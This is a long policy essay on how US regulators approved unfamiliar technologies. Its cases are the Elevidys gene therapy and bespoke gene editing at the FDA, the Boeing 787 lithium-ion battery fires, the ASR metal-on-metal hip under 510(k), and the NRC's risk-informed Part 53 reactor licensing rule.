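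The FDA's clinical, statistical and pharmacology teams all recommended against approving Elevidys because they considered the subgroup results insufficient, according to Citeline's *Sarepta’s Elevidys*. Outside advisers had voted 8 to 6 in favour. Peter Marks, who ran the biologics centre, overruled the reviewers, BioPharma Dive reported, and in June 2023 approved the therapy for children aged four and five. In his memo, Marks argued that function in this age group had correlated with the level of micro-dystrophin, so the protein met the legal test for a surrogate.

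The confirmatory trial, EMBARK, enrolled 125 boys aged four to seven. According to the FDA's review, each boy received either a placebo or 1.33 × 10¹⁴ copies of the gene per kilogram of body weight, and the groups later swapped. After a year the treated boys had gained 2.6 points on the movement scale and the placebo group had gained 1.9. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four, so the trial missed its main endpoint. But treated boys got up from the floor about 0.6 seconds faster and walked ten metres about 0.4 seconds faster. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects that statistical tests could not verify these results, because the trial's plan allowed formal tests of them only if the trial met its main endpoint. It adds that micro-dystrophin levels had not shown clinical relevance in another company's Duchenne trial.

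Citeline's *Déjà Vu* reports that EMBARK's result convinced the reviewers that Elevidys did not work. Marks cited the totality of the evidence and overruled them again. In June 2024 he gave full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, after concluding in an FDA memo that the data had verified a clinical benefit. He also gave accelerated approval for those who could not walk, although EMBARK had enrolled none of them.

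In March 2025 Sarepta announced that a teenage boy had died of acute liver failure after receiving its gene therapy Elevidys, and a second death followed in June. Neither boy could walk. The liver absorbs much of any infusion of AAV, the virus that delivers the gene. Doctors set the dose by weight, so a 60-kilogram teenager receives three times as much virus as a 20-kilogram child. A man in a Sarepta trial of a different therapy that used the same viral shell also died of liver failure.

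Marks had already left under pressure from the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Vinay Prasad, an academic who had criticised the Elevidys approvals, replaced him in May. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company refused, then agreed three days later. At the end of the month it resumed supplying patients who could walk. The agency also withdrew a "platform technology" designation that would have helped Sarepta reuse data on the viral shell in later applications.

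In November 2025 the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to Elevidys and limited its use to patients aged four and over who can walk. Becker's Hospital Review's *After patient deaths, FDA to trim gene therapy's approval* reported three deaths among more than 900 people treated, two of which the agency attributed to the therapy. That is about one attributed death per 450 patients. Both were among patients who could not walk, a smaller group, so the risk for them was higher. The FDA also ordered a study of 200 patients, followed for at least 12 months. At a risk of one in 450, the study has only about a one-in-three chance of including a fatal case, so it will be more useful for measuring liver injuries that patients survive.

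### A treatment for one infant

While the liver deaths were coming to light, doctors in Philadelphia were treating KJ Muldoon, a baby born in August 2024 with a disease closely related to Gelsinger's. He too could not clear ammonia, but his mutation was in a different gene. According to *FDAs Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026), from the Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society (OTS), he was on a list for a liver transplant, and the FDA cleared his experimental treatment after one week of review; the law allows 30 days.

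Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia had spent about six months designing a base editor to correct a single letter of KJ's DNA. They packed the instructions for it into tiny droplets of fat, which travel to the liver. Because the droplets contain no virus, doctors could start with a very low dose in February 2025, monitor him, and give two larger doses in March and April, which gave them some of the control that a single infusion takes away. KJ could then eat more protein, and doctors halved the dose of one of his drugs. They did not take a liver biopsy because it would have been risky for him, so nobody knows how many of his cells carry the correction.

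KJ's treatment might never suit another child, so no company could run an ordinary trial of it. It could not win approval under the FDA's usual expectations, so each new patient would need another research permission.

### The plausible mechanism pathway

In November 2025 Prasad and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Critics found it short on detail, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s Bespoke Pathway To Focus on Gene Editing and RNA-Based Treatments*, and the agency filled some of the gaps in February 2026 with draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. A developer would have to:

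- identify a specific abnormality with a clear link to the disease
- aim the treatment at that abnormality, or close to it
- know how the disease runs in people who go untreated
- confirm that the treatment reached or edited its target
- show that patients improved.

KJ's treatment does well on this list, apart from the missing biopsy.

The framework does not change the law, so the FDA still asks for substantial evidence of effectiveness. The agency expects that evidence to come from one well-controlled trial, which may be the first in humans, plus confirmatory evidence such as laboratory proof that the edit happened. If a randomised trial is not feasible, developers can compare patients' condition after treatment with their condition before it and with records of untreated patients.

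Before-and-after comparisons are convincing when a disease progresses quickly and the change is dramatic, but they can mislead badly otherwise. In the EMBARK trial, boys on placebo gained 1.9 points in a year because young children with Duchenne still learn new movements as they grow. A before-and-after comparison would have credited that gain to even a useless treatment. The FDA acknowledges the problem and asks for robust records of untreated patients when decline is slow.

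The larger departure from drug rules is in what counts as one product. If 40 different mutations in one gene cause the same disease, a company could use the same editor and droplets for all of them and change only the guide RNA. FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), a draft issued on 27 October, sets out how one biologics licence could cover many such variants. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, a summary from Michigan's biotechnology trade association, explains that the company would define in advance which components may vary, and within what limits. A new guide inside those limits would count as a manufacturing change, which the company might support with only earlier clinical results and laboratory tests. It would still have to check each combination of guide and editor for edits in the wrong place. The company would need FDA's approval before widening the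 limits.

In the 1980s the FDA tied each protein to its manufacturing process, but under the new draft a company could deliberately change the active part of a treatment and keep its licence. That is defensible if the guide only chooses the site and laboratory tests reliably show where else it might act. MichBio notes that the draft does not establish that laboratory findings predict how patients fare. Sarepta's experience also shows that products with the same carrier can share its dangers.

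The agency also issued draft guidance in April on testing the safety of genome editing, and in June on reusing knowledge from one editing product in the next. Comments on the October draft closed on 27 November, and it remains a non-binding proposal. It is also unclear who will pay. In The Scientist's article *FDA Proposes Speedy Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, one of the people involved in making KJ's treatment said that companies had manufactured it at their own risk, and that the February draft did not make clear whether the FDA expected them to keep doing so.

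### Too slow, or too lenient?

Prasad, who helped design the pathway, also became the main example cited by people who think the FDA is too slow. He overruled his reviewers to deny or delay several products, according to *This Week at FDA* (2026), a bulletin from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. One was uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder that no treatment slows. The company had reported that the disease progressed 75 per cent more slowly over three years in patients on the higher dose. But it had three-year data for only 12 of these patients, and it compared them with records of untreated people.

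Prasad left at the end of April 2026 and Makary in May. Prasad's successor, Szarama, lasted three weeks. BioSpace's *Prasad ally Szarama exits CBER after 3 weeks as FDA cleanout continues* counted the next head, the former drug executive Karim Mikhail, as the biologics centre's sixth leader since January 2025. UniQure then decided to apply for approval after all, a reversal that BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy* says reflects major shifts at the agency. The FDA made Mikhail's appointment permanent on 8 September, Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. The agency still has no full-time commissioner. In *The week in charts* (2026), Gardner writes that the White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, for lack of Senate support, and that Kennedy had just turned to Sara Brenner because the acting commissioner was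 preparing to leave.

Families who call the FDA too slow have a serious argument, because a boy with Duchenne who waits for a better trial loses muscle that no later treatment can restore. Critics on the other side, such as Public Citizen, answer that Elevidys reached the market on weak evidence. An AAV infusion also uses up what may be a boy's only chance at this kind of therapy. These critics have the better case on Elevidys, especially on the 2024 extension to patients who could not walk. By then the agency had seen the confirmatory trial miss its main endpoint, and it had no comparable trial in that group. KJ's treatment is a much better argument for flexibility, because his disease was likely to kill him or damage his brain, the edit targeted its known cause, and no larger trial was possible.

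The FDA's standard for approval also changed with its personnel. Marks overruled reviewers to approve a treatment on thin evidence, and Prasad overruled them to hold one back, both under the same statute. The results of a trial with a dozen patients rarely settle whether to approve a treatment, so the decision depends a good deal on the director's tolerance for risk. In the Elevidys case, the reviewers at least left a public record of their objections. At the end of June 2026 the acting head of the Office of Therapeutic Products stepped down, and Gardner (2026) reported in *Top FDA gene and cell therapy regulator to step down* that Mikhail would run that office as well as the centre above it. While one person holds both jobs, there is one fewer senior official to disagree with the director.

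## Approvals that carried old assumptions over, 2005 to 2014

FDA reviewers could see at once that a gene therapy was unlike a pill, and they argued openly about what evidence it needed. Such differences are harder to notice when a new technology does a familiar job. Between 2005 and 2011 the FDA cleared an all-metal artificial hip and the FAA approved the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787, both partly on the records of older products. The hip and the batteries then failed in ways that those records did not reveal.

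### A new battery under old rules

In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries in the 787, its new long-haul airliner. Airliners had relied on nickel-cadmium and lead-acid batteries, which store less energy for their weight. Each 787 would carry two large batteries of the same model, with eight cells each. The main battery would power essential electronics, and the other would start the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity on the ground.

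A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes separated by a thin plastic film and soaked in a liquid that conducts ions. If the cell gets hot enough, its materials begin to react and give off heat, which speeds up the reactions. This cycle, called thermal runaway, can continue even after the original cause has gone. Pressure builds until the cell vents hot gas and liquid, and the heat can set off the same process in the next cell. Overcharging can start thermal runaway, and so can a short circuit inside a cell, for instance where a stray metal particle pierces the film.

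The FAA's battery rules dated from 1965, with additions in 1977 and 1978 after nickel-cadmium batteries caught fire in small aircraft. In its *Special Conditions* (2007), the FAA acknowledged that these rules did not adequately cover lithium-ion batteries. For example, it had never applied its fire rule for flammable fluids to batteries, because the liquid in the older types does not burn.

The FAA therefore wrote nine special conditions for the 787's batteries, using the same method as for fly-by-wire controls. Under Condition 2, the design "must preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Condition 7, on controlling the charge, closely followed the 1978 rule for nickel-cadmium batteries. The pilots' union asked the FAA to require a way to put out a battery fire in flight. The FAA replied that its conditions were meant to prevent such fires,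 and left them unchanged.

### One nail through one cell

The FAA had identified the hazard more than five years before it caused trouble. According to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, the problem was the evidence the FAA accepted.

Boeing's safety assessment found that only overcharging could make a battery vent with fire, and the company added protections meant to keep such events below one per billion flight hours. It expected a short circuit inside a cell to release smoke but no fire, without destroying the neighbouring cells, and it expected the ventilation to clear the smoke.

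This expectation rested largely on a November 2006 test by GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries. Its engineers drove a steel nail through one charged cell to short-circuit it. The cell vented smoke, and the cells beside it warmed up but did not vent. The test used a single pre-production battery at the usual temperature of its compartment, without the wire that would ground its case to the aircraft.

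To estimate the failure rate, Boeing used the record of about 14,000 similar cells that GS Yuasa had made for industrial use, none of which had failed. Boeing concluded that a 787 battery cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The statistical method was normal industry practice, but the NTSB found no documented analysis of whether the industrial cells had operated under comparable conditions. Cells in an airliner also undergo repeated changes of altitude, which might cause failures that never occur on the ground.

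The FAA knew of two earlier warnings. In the same month as the nail test, a development battery went into thermal runaway and started a fire at the company building the charger. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit, followed by overcharging of another cell. In July 2009 a battery vented during a ground test, and Boeing and its suppliers again blamed an internal short circuit. After both events, the suppliers mainly improved protection against faulty charging.

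### Two failures in 52,000 hours

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The aircraft had flown only 169 hours. A mechanic saw flames at the APU battery, where a short circuit in one cell had set off the other seven. Nine days later the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. The FAA grounded American 787s that day, and other countries followed.

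By then, all the 787s in service had flown a total of fewer than 52,000 hours. Boeing had predicted one event per 10 million hours, or about 0.005 events in that much flying, but there had been two. The observed rate of one per 26,000 hours was about 385 times the prediction. Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even the bottom of the 95 per cent confidence interval is more than 40 times what Boeing predicted. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about one in 74,000.

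Later tests showed that a single nail test could prove little. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) describes one test in which only the pierced cell vented in a cool, grounded battery, and another in which all eight cells vented in an ungrounded battery at its maximum operating temperature. The Japan Transport Safety Board, or JTSB (2014), got thermal runaway with the ground wire fitted but not without it. Temperature and wiring both seemed to affect the result, and nobody had varied either in 2006.

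No investigator established what caused the original short circuits. The NTSB saw wrinkled electrodes and metal debris in GS Yuasa's manufacturing process, either of which could cause a short circuit. French investigators objected that nobody had found debris in the failed battery.

### What the FAA did not ask

The NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of an internal short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing this. At a hearing, Boeing and FAA witnesses said they had believed only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature, known as thermal runaway. They had also read condition 2 as covering only failures that ended in fire. The FAA therefore never required a test in which one cell went into thermal runaway inside a complete, installed battery.

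The FAA's reviewers also did not ask Boeing to justify its assumption that one failing cell would not affect the others. The safety assessment did not state that assumption explicitly, and no available minutes of the monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA mention it. Boeing said it had followed draft FAA guidance, which told applicants to justify their assumptions and to add a safety margin where they could not. The reviewers did not notice that Boeing had done neither. The FAA also had not audited GS Yuasa, because it classed the battery as redundant and therefore non-critical.

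Boeing set the battery's maximum operating temperature at 158 °F (70 °C), a limit carried over from nickel-cadmium batteries in other aircraft. In the NTSB's tests, the lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at 144 °F (62 °C). The French investigators disputed this result because the instrument could not reliably detect such slow heating below 85 °C. Even if they were right, the nickel-cadmium limit was not evidence that lithium-ion cells were safe at the same temperature.

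In April 2013 the FAA let the 787 fly again with redesigned batteries. Boeing added insulation between the cells and put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure, with a duct to carry smoke outside. These changes were meant to limit the damage if a cell failed, whatever the cause. They proved useful in January 2014, when a cell vented in a parked 787 at Narita. According to the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014), a technician noticed white smoke coming from under the fuselage.

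### Hips and substantial equivalence

The FDA's usual route for medical devices depends even more on older products. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes by risk. Congress intended the riskiest, class III, to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. For most other devices, a company could use a simpler procedure, named 510(k) after its section of the statute. The company had to show that its device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate.

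The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, and so on back to products sold before 1976, many of which the FDA had never assessed. *Left to Their Own Devices* explains that a device with different technology from its predicate can qualify if it raises no new issues of safety or effectiveness, and reports that 14 per cent of cleared devices differ from their predicates in this way.

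In an artificial hip, a ball on a stem set in the thigh bone turns in a cup fixed to the pelvis. The ball is usually metal and the cup's lining is usually plastic, which wears. Supporters of metal-on-metal hips expected them to wear less and last longer. These hips were in class III, but Congress had let such devices use 510(k) temporarily, until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for these decisions, but at the end of 2012, 19 types of class III device were still using the temporary route.

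### The ancestors of the ASR

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, applied to sell its ASR metal-on-metal cup system in March 2004, and the FDA cleared it in August 2005. In its *510(k) Summary* (2005), DePuy Orthopaedics named three predicates and argued that the ASR resembled them in design, material and intended use. In January 2008 the FDA cleared another version, the ASR 300, which had the original ASR as one of its predicates. Both then served as predicates for the ASR XL, which the FDA cleared that July, 86 days after receiving the application. The file, which Innolitics published as *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, contains no clinical data. DePuy described the product as a "line extension" that added larger sizes.

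Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the chain back through 95 devices and more than five decades to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, Ring and Sivash. Surgeons had long since abandoned all three because too many patients needed a second operation to repair or replace them. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the ASR XL also took its main features from separate predicates, and no earlier device had combined them.

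The 2005 clearance covered ASR XL cups 44 to 62 millimetres across, so American surgeons could use most sizes three years before July 2008, the clearance date that Ardaugh and colleagues give. The 2008 decision covered only cups 64 to 70 millimetres across.

Long ancestries are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found that 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 had a median of 33 ancestors each, across about seven generations. Each comparison between a device and its predecessor may be reasonable, but the differences can add up over generations.

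### Failure and recall

As the ASR's metal surfaces rubbed together, they shed tiny particles of cobalt and chromium, which could inflame the tissue around the joint. Some hips were failing before the patient felt any pain. According to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, Australia's national joint registry, which tracks how long implants last, reported high failure rates for the ASR in 2007. The FDA cleared both later versions after that report, and DePuy's published summary for the ASR XL does not mention the registry.

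In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 per cent of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy had withdrawn the product from Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) lists device design as the cause. Patients were to have check-ups at least yearly for five years, and doctors were to consider blood tests for metal in those with symptoms. RAPS (2013) reported that nearly 10,000 lawsuits were pending by January 2013.

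A fairly small trial could have found the problem. Among 200 patients with the ASR XL, about 26 would have needed another operation within five years, compared with about six of 200 with typical hips. But the trial could have taken years, and DePuy would have had to wait. The FDA proposed requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips in January 2013 and imposed the requirement in 2016, 40 years after Congress had first intended it.

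### The same job, a different failure

Reviewers were reassured that both products functioned like earlier ones. The 787's batteries did the work of nickel-cadmium batteries, and engineers protected them most heavily against overcharging, a known danger. That protection did not cover heat spreading from a cell that had failed for another reason. The ASR was a ball and cup made of an accepted alloy. Its application compared shapes, materials and uses, but those comparisons did not measure how much metal the joint would shed in a patient. Metal-on-metal hips had failed before, but the chain of predicates let a company rely on abandoned designs without explaining why surgeons had abandoned them.

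The FAA and the FDA went wrong at different points. The FAA wrote a condition that covered the hazard but then accepted weak proof that Boeing had met it. Under the legal test for the hip, FDA reviewers had to compare it with earlier devices instead of asking whether it was safe. The FDA had also used an existing category for Humulin, but its reviewers had looked for hazards that the new method might add.

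### The case for the quick routes

Special conditions have a good record overall. The 787's certification included them on 13 other subjects, and none of these has become known for a failure like the battery's. A joint review by Boeing and the FAA concluded in 2014 that the aircraft was soundly designed, though both were judging their own work. Waiting for a general rule could have delayed lithium-ion batteries for many years, since the FAA still handled them this way in *Special conditions* (2022). But to avoid the failures of 2013, the FAA needed a better test under condition 2, not a new rule. After the fleet was grounded, Boeing redesigned and tested the battery in about three months.

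The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through 510(k), including many that now use AI. Most are modest changes to low- or moderate-risk products, and a five-year trial would often outlast the product. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3 per cent of devices rely on a recalled predicate, and notes that experts disagree about whether the whole approach is unsound or only its use for risky or complex devices. The ASR supports the narrower criticism, because it belonged to a class that Congress had marked for full review in 1976. Full review does not guarantee safety either. Rita Redberg, the senior author of the ASR study, told her university, UCSF (2013), that premarket approval does not always involve randomised trials.

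Registries can make a quick approval route safer at much lower cost than long trials. In Australia's registry, the ASR's excess failures were visible nine months after surgery, long before a five-year trial would have finished. A regulator that acted on such data could clear an implant quickly and still stop its sale before most of the harm occurred.

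## A licensing rule for any kind of reactor, 2006 to 2026

Reactor accidents are too rare for regulators to rely on a register of failures like the one that exposed problems with the ASR hip, so they have to judge an unfamiliar reactor mostly by calculation. Part 53, the first NRC licensing rule for every type of reactor, relies heavily on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates how often accidents would occur and how bad they would be, summed over many possible sequences of events.

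Engineers begin a PRA with a fault, such as a broken pipe or a power cut. They then work out what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. Each possible chain of events is called an event sequence. To get its frequency, they multiply the frequency of the first fault by the probability of each later failure. They separately estimate how much radioactive material would escape.

A government-funded team led by MIT professor Norman Rasmussen finished the first full PRA of American nuclear power plants in 1975. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that the rules focused on. In March 1979, a stuck valve let cooling water escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the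 emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

American plants had by then run for about 450 reactor-years, so Rasmussen's figure implied only about a 2 per cent chance of such an accident. One event cannot prove the figure wrong, but a review panel had already concluded in 1978 that the study understated its uncertainty. The study was more useful for showing which accidents mattered than for predicting how often they would happen.

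### Comparing accidents with a target

For decades the NRC used probabilistic risk assessment mainly to supplement its rules for water-cooled plants. The Licensing Modernization Project, which industry led and the Department of Energy partly funded, made it the starting point for licensing other reactors. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published the method in 2019 as NEI 18-04. The NRC endorsed it in June 2020 in Regulatory Guide 1.233, which made it an accepted way to comply with the existing rules.

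An applicant lists the event sequences for its plant and groups similar ones. For each group, engineers estimate how often it would occur and the radiation dose that a person at the plant's boundary would receive in the 30 days after a release began. They plot the two numbers and compare the point with a target curve, which allows higher doses for rarer events.

| Category of event | Expected frequency for the plant | Target dose at the boundary |
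|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | Once in 100 years or more often | 0.1 rem for a yearly event, rising to 1 rem |
| Design basis event | Once in 100 to once in 10,000 years | 1 rem, rising to 25 rem |
| Beyond design basis event | Once in 10,000 to once in 2 million years | 25 rem, rising to 750 rem |

The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources, and a dose of 750 rem is usually fatal. The method also limits the total risk from all accident sequences combined. For people living within a mile of the plant, the average chance of an early death from an accident must stay below one in 2 million a year.

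In an invented example, engineers at a helium-cooled plant expect a large helium leak once in 20 years, and the valves that should stop it fail once in every 50 attempts. The sequence of a leak followed by valve failure therefore has a frequency of 1/20 × 1/50, or once in 1,000 years. That is halfway between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years on the graph's logarithmic scale, and the target there is 5 rem. If the calculated dose is 3 rem, the sequence meets the target. If the back-up cooling also fails, which happens once in 100 attempts, the frequency falls to once in 100,000 years and the target rises to about 110 rem.

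The result depends on the failure rates. If the valves really fail once in every five attempts, the first sequence happens once in 100 years, the target is 1 rem, and the same plant misses it. The method therefore requires an uncertainty range for each frequency. When the range crosses the boundary between two categories, engineers have to consider the sequence under both.

Engineers then identify the equipment that the plant needs to keep design basis events within the target. This equipment is classed as "safety-related" and must meet the strictest quality requirements. The method still ends with a fixed test of the traditional kind, in which engineers recalculate the accidents with pessimistic assumptions and only the safety-related equipment working, and the dose must stay under 25 rem.

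### From the 2006 notice to the 2024 proposal

The NRC had considered a rule for all reactors well before this method existed. According to the NRC's *Part 53* overview, the agency described its early ideas in a public notice in 2006. No proposed rule followed. In August 2012 the agency told Congress that its safety philosophy applied to every technology, but that its specific and prescriptive rules "clearly focus on the current fleet" of water-cooled plants. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 required the NRC to write a framework for all reactors but made using that framework optional.

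In March 2020, without waiting for the new rule, a start-up called Oklo applied to build and run the Aurora, a reactor producing about 1.5 megawatts of electricity from metallic uranium fuel. World Nuclear News' *NRC to begin first-of-a-kind licence review* reports that the agency at first struggled to decide whether the application was complete enough to review, because it had little precedent. Oklo argued that, for such a small reactor, it could show safety by analysing a single worst-case accident.

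In January 2022 the NRC denied the application because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents or about which equipment was safety-related. The company and the agency had not agreed on what evidence should replace the usual analyses, and the NRC did not endorse the new risk method until three months after Oklo applied. The rules for water-cooled reactors did not directly cause the refusal, and Oklo could apply again.

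NRC staff began releasing parts of a draft rule in November 2020 and held dozens of public meetings. Companies disagreed about how much the rule should depend on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), so the staff wrote two versions, according to their paper *Alternative Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Approaches to Advanced Reactor Regulation* (2024). Framework A used PRA to guide the design and to justify more flexible operation. Framework B kept the traditional approach, in which the designer shows that the plant can withstand a fixed set of accidents, and used risk calculations mainly as a check. Some companies preferred B because it matched international standards and they hoped to sell reactors abroad.

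Framework B also offered an option for very small reactors. If a company could show that even a severe accident would cause little harm off-site, it would not have to estimate how often each accident sequence would occur. Oklo had tried a similar approach.

The staff sent both frameworks to the commissioners in March 2023. A year later the commissioners removed Framework B and told the staff to find another place for its ideas, perhaps in the existing rules. The proposal that the NRC published on 30 October 2024 had no alternative to PRA. The NRC received 152 submissions about it, containing 915 separate comments (NRC 2026).

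Congress and the president both intervened while the NRC was writing the rule. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the agency to add efficiency to its mission statement and to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. The commissioners approved the final Part 53 on 25 March 2026, almost two years before Congress's deadline. The rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), came into force on 29 April.

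### What Part 53 changes

Part 53 does not require the single-failure criterion, under which a safety function must still work if any one component fails. It replaces single-failure assumptions and worst-case analyses with a systematic evaluation of risk, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

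Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of all failures affect both pumps, for example because of a bad batch of parts, they fail together about once in 1,000 attempts. The single-failure criterion treats both cases the same, because one pump is always left after a single failure. A probabilistic risk assessment distinguishes them if engineers know what share of failures affects both pumps.

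Applicants still have to provide defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. Under Part 53's definition, which CustomsMobile reproduces, no single layer may be "exclusively relied upon", however robust.

Part 53 also allows functional containment, a set of barriers that together hold in radioactive material, in place of a leak-tight building. In December 2018, the commissioners had accepted the idea for reactors not cooled by water, about 30 years after their staff first raised it. At Long Mott, a helium-cooled plant planned for the Texas coast, the NRC lists the barriers as the fuel kernel, the ceramic layers around it, the surrounding fuel material and the boundary that holds the helium.

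The rule also changes how reactors can be staffed and where they can be built. If a plant does not need operators to limit an accident, its staff can run the reactor under a general licence, without the NRC licensing each operator individually. Operators may also work from a remote site. The agency has long preferred to keep reactors away from dense populations, but a company can now propose a site within a centre of more than about 25,000 residents if it compares the risks to society with the benefits. A factory can load fuel into a reactor before shipping it to the site.

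The final rule was looser than the proposal in some respects. It lets applicants use "other systematic risk evaluations" instead of a PRA, which restores some of the flexibility that the commissioners had removed with Framework B. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) reports that the agency also dropped a requirement that plants run a programme to keep the public's radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC said a reference to its general radiation rules was sufficient.

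### A sodium-cooled plant under the old rules

Three weeks before the commissioners approved Part 53, they authorised a construction permit for Natrium, a reactor that the new rule might seem to have been written for. TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, plans to build the 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The design draws partly on the earlier PRISM concept. The NRC (2026) described the 4 March decision as its first approval of a commercial reactor not cooled by light water in more than 40 years.

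TerraPower had applied in March 2024 under Part 50 and used the new risk method as NEI 18-04 describes it. The staff's technical review took about 18 months and, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*, finished ahead of schedule and 11 per cent under budget. The company still needs an operating licence, also under Part 50.

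The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* lists three earlier permits since 2023 for reactors not cooled by water, all of them test or research reactors. Long Mott then received a permit. Its owner applied in March 2025, and the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026), which staff completed in October, found that the application met the Part 50 requirements. The permit was the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, according to the NRC (2026).

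So an agency using its old rules with new guidance could license both a sodium-cooled and a helium-cooled plant. According to Nucleation Capital's *NRC Unveils Final Part 53* (2026), an NRC official said that the new framework could bring approvals in 18 months or less. The Natrium review had already taken about that long under Part 50.

Companies can rely on Part 53 more than on guidance, which the NRC can revise without rulemaking. The NRC points out that the rule also spares applicants the exemptions they needed before, which guidance could not do. A 2023 estimate quoted by Nucleation Capital put the savings from a single applicant at $53.6 million to $68.2 million, which is useful but small next to the billions that a first plant costs. The provisions on staffing, remote operation and factory fuelling probably matter more to companies that want to sell many small reactors than to TerraPower,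 which is building a large plant with its own control room.

In July 2026 the NRC also proposed a 553-page revision of its older rules (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, applicants under Parts 50 and 52 could propose risk-based alternatives to prescriptive requirements and depart from the General Design Criteria, the basic requirements for water-cooled plants, without an exemption. The siting rules would allow reactors in more densely populated areas when an assessment of risks and benefits justified it. These changes would remove much of the difference between Part 53 and the older rules. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

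### How far to trust the numbers

Critics of risk-based licensing worry most about losing fixed margins. The 2200 °F limit on cladding temperature protects a plant even against errors its designers did not foresee, but a PRA covers only the accident sequences that someone has thought to include. In the 1966 accident at Fermi 1, the metal that blocked the coolant had come loose from a plate that the designers had added late in construction as a safety measure. An analyst listing possible accidents beforehand could easily have missed this one, and the calculated risk would then have left it out. Boeing's assessment of the 787 battery similarly omitted a fire that spread from one short-circuited cell.

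A second concern is the shortage of operating data. In the helium example above, engineers would need about 150 tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the valves fail no more than once in 50 attempts. They would need about 3,000 such tests to show a rate of no more than once in 1,000. Water-cooled plants have thousands of reactor-years of records for pumps, valves and pipes. US commercial experience with sodium and helium comes from three plants, all of which had closed by 1989.

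One commenter on the proposal wanted a small expert panel to oversee each new reactor type for its first five to seven years of operation, with Part 53 applying only after that. The NRC agreed that first-of-a-kind designs would be hard to review, but replied that early talks with applicants and later inspections could deal with most of the difficulty. That answer is reasonable for a construction permit, because the operating licence comes later. It is less convincing for a thinly staffed plant near a town, because staff and distance protect people even from accidents the calculation missed. The flexible staffing and siting provisions should therefore require stronger evidence than the change to the single-failure criterion.

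Other critics object to political pressure. The executive order told the NRC to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months and to reconsider the principle of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, who said he was removed without cause. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticised the Natrium review as rushed and objected that the plant would have no conventional containment building.

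Staff had drafted the main features of Part 53 by 2023, before the order, so the order cannot explain them. It may explain why the agency later dropped the dose programme, since that change was in line with the order. The NRC denied that the rule lowers safety requirements, and wrote that companies must justify each new flexibility with an adequate safety evaluation.

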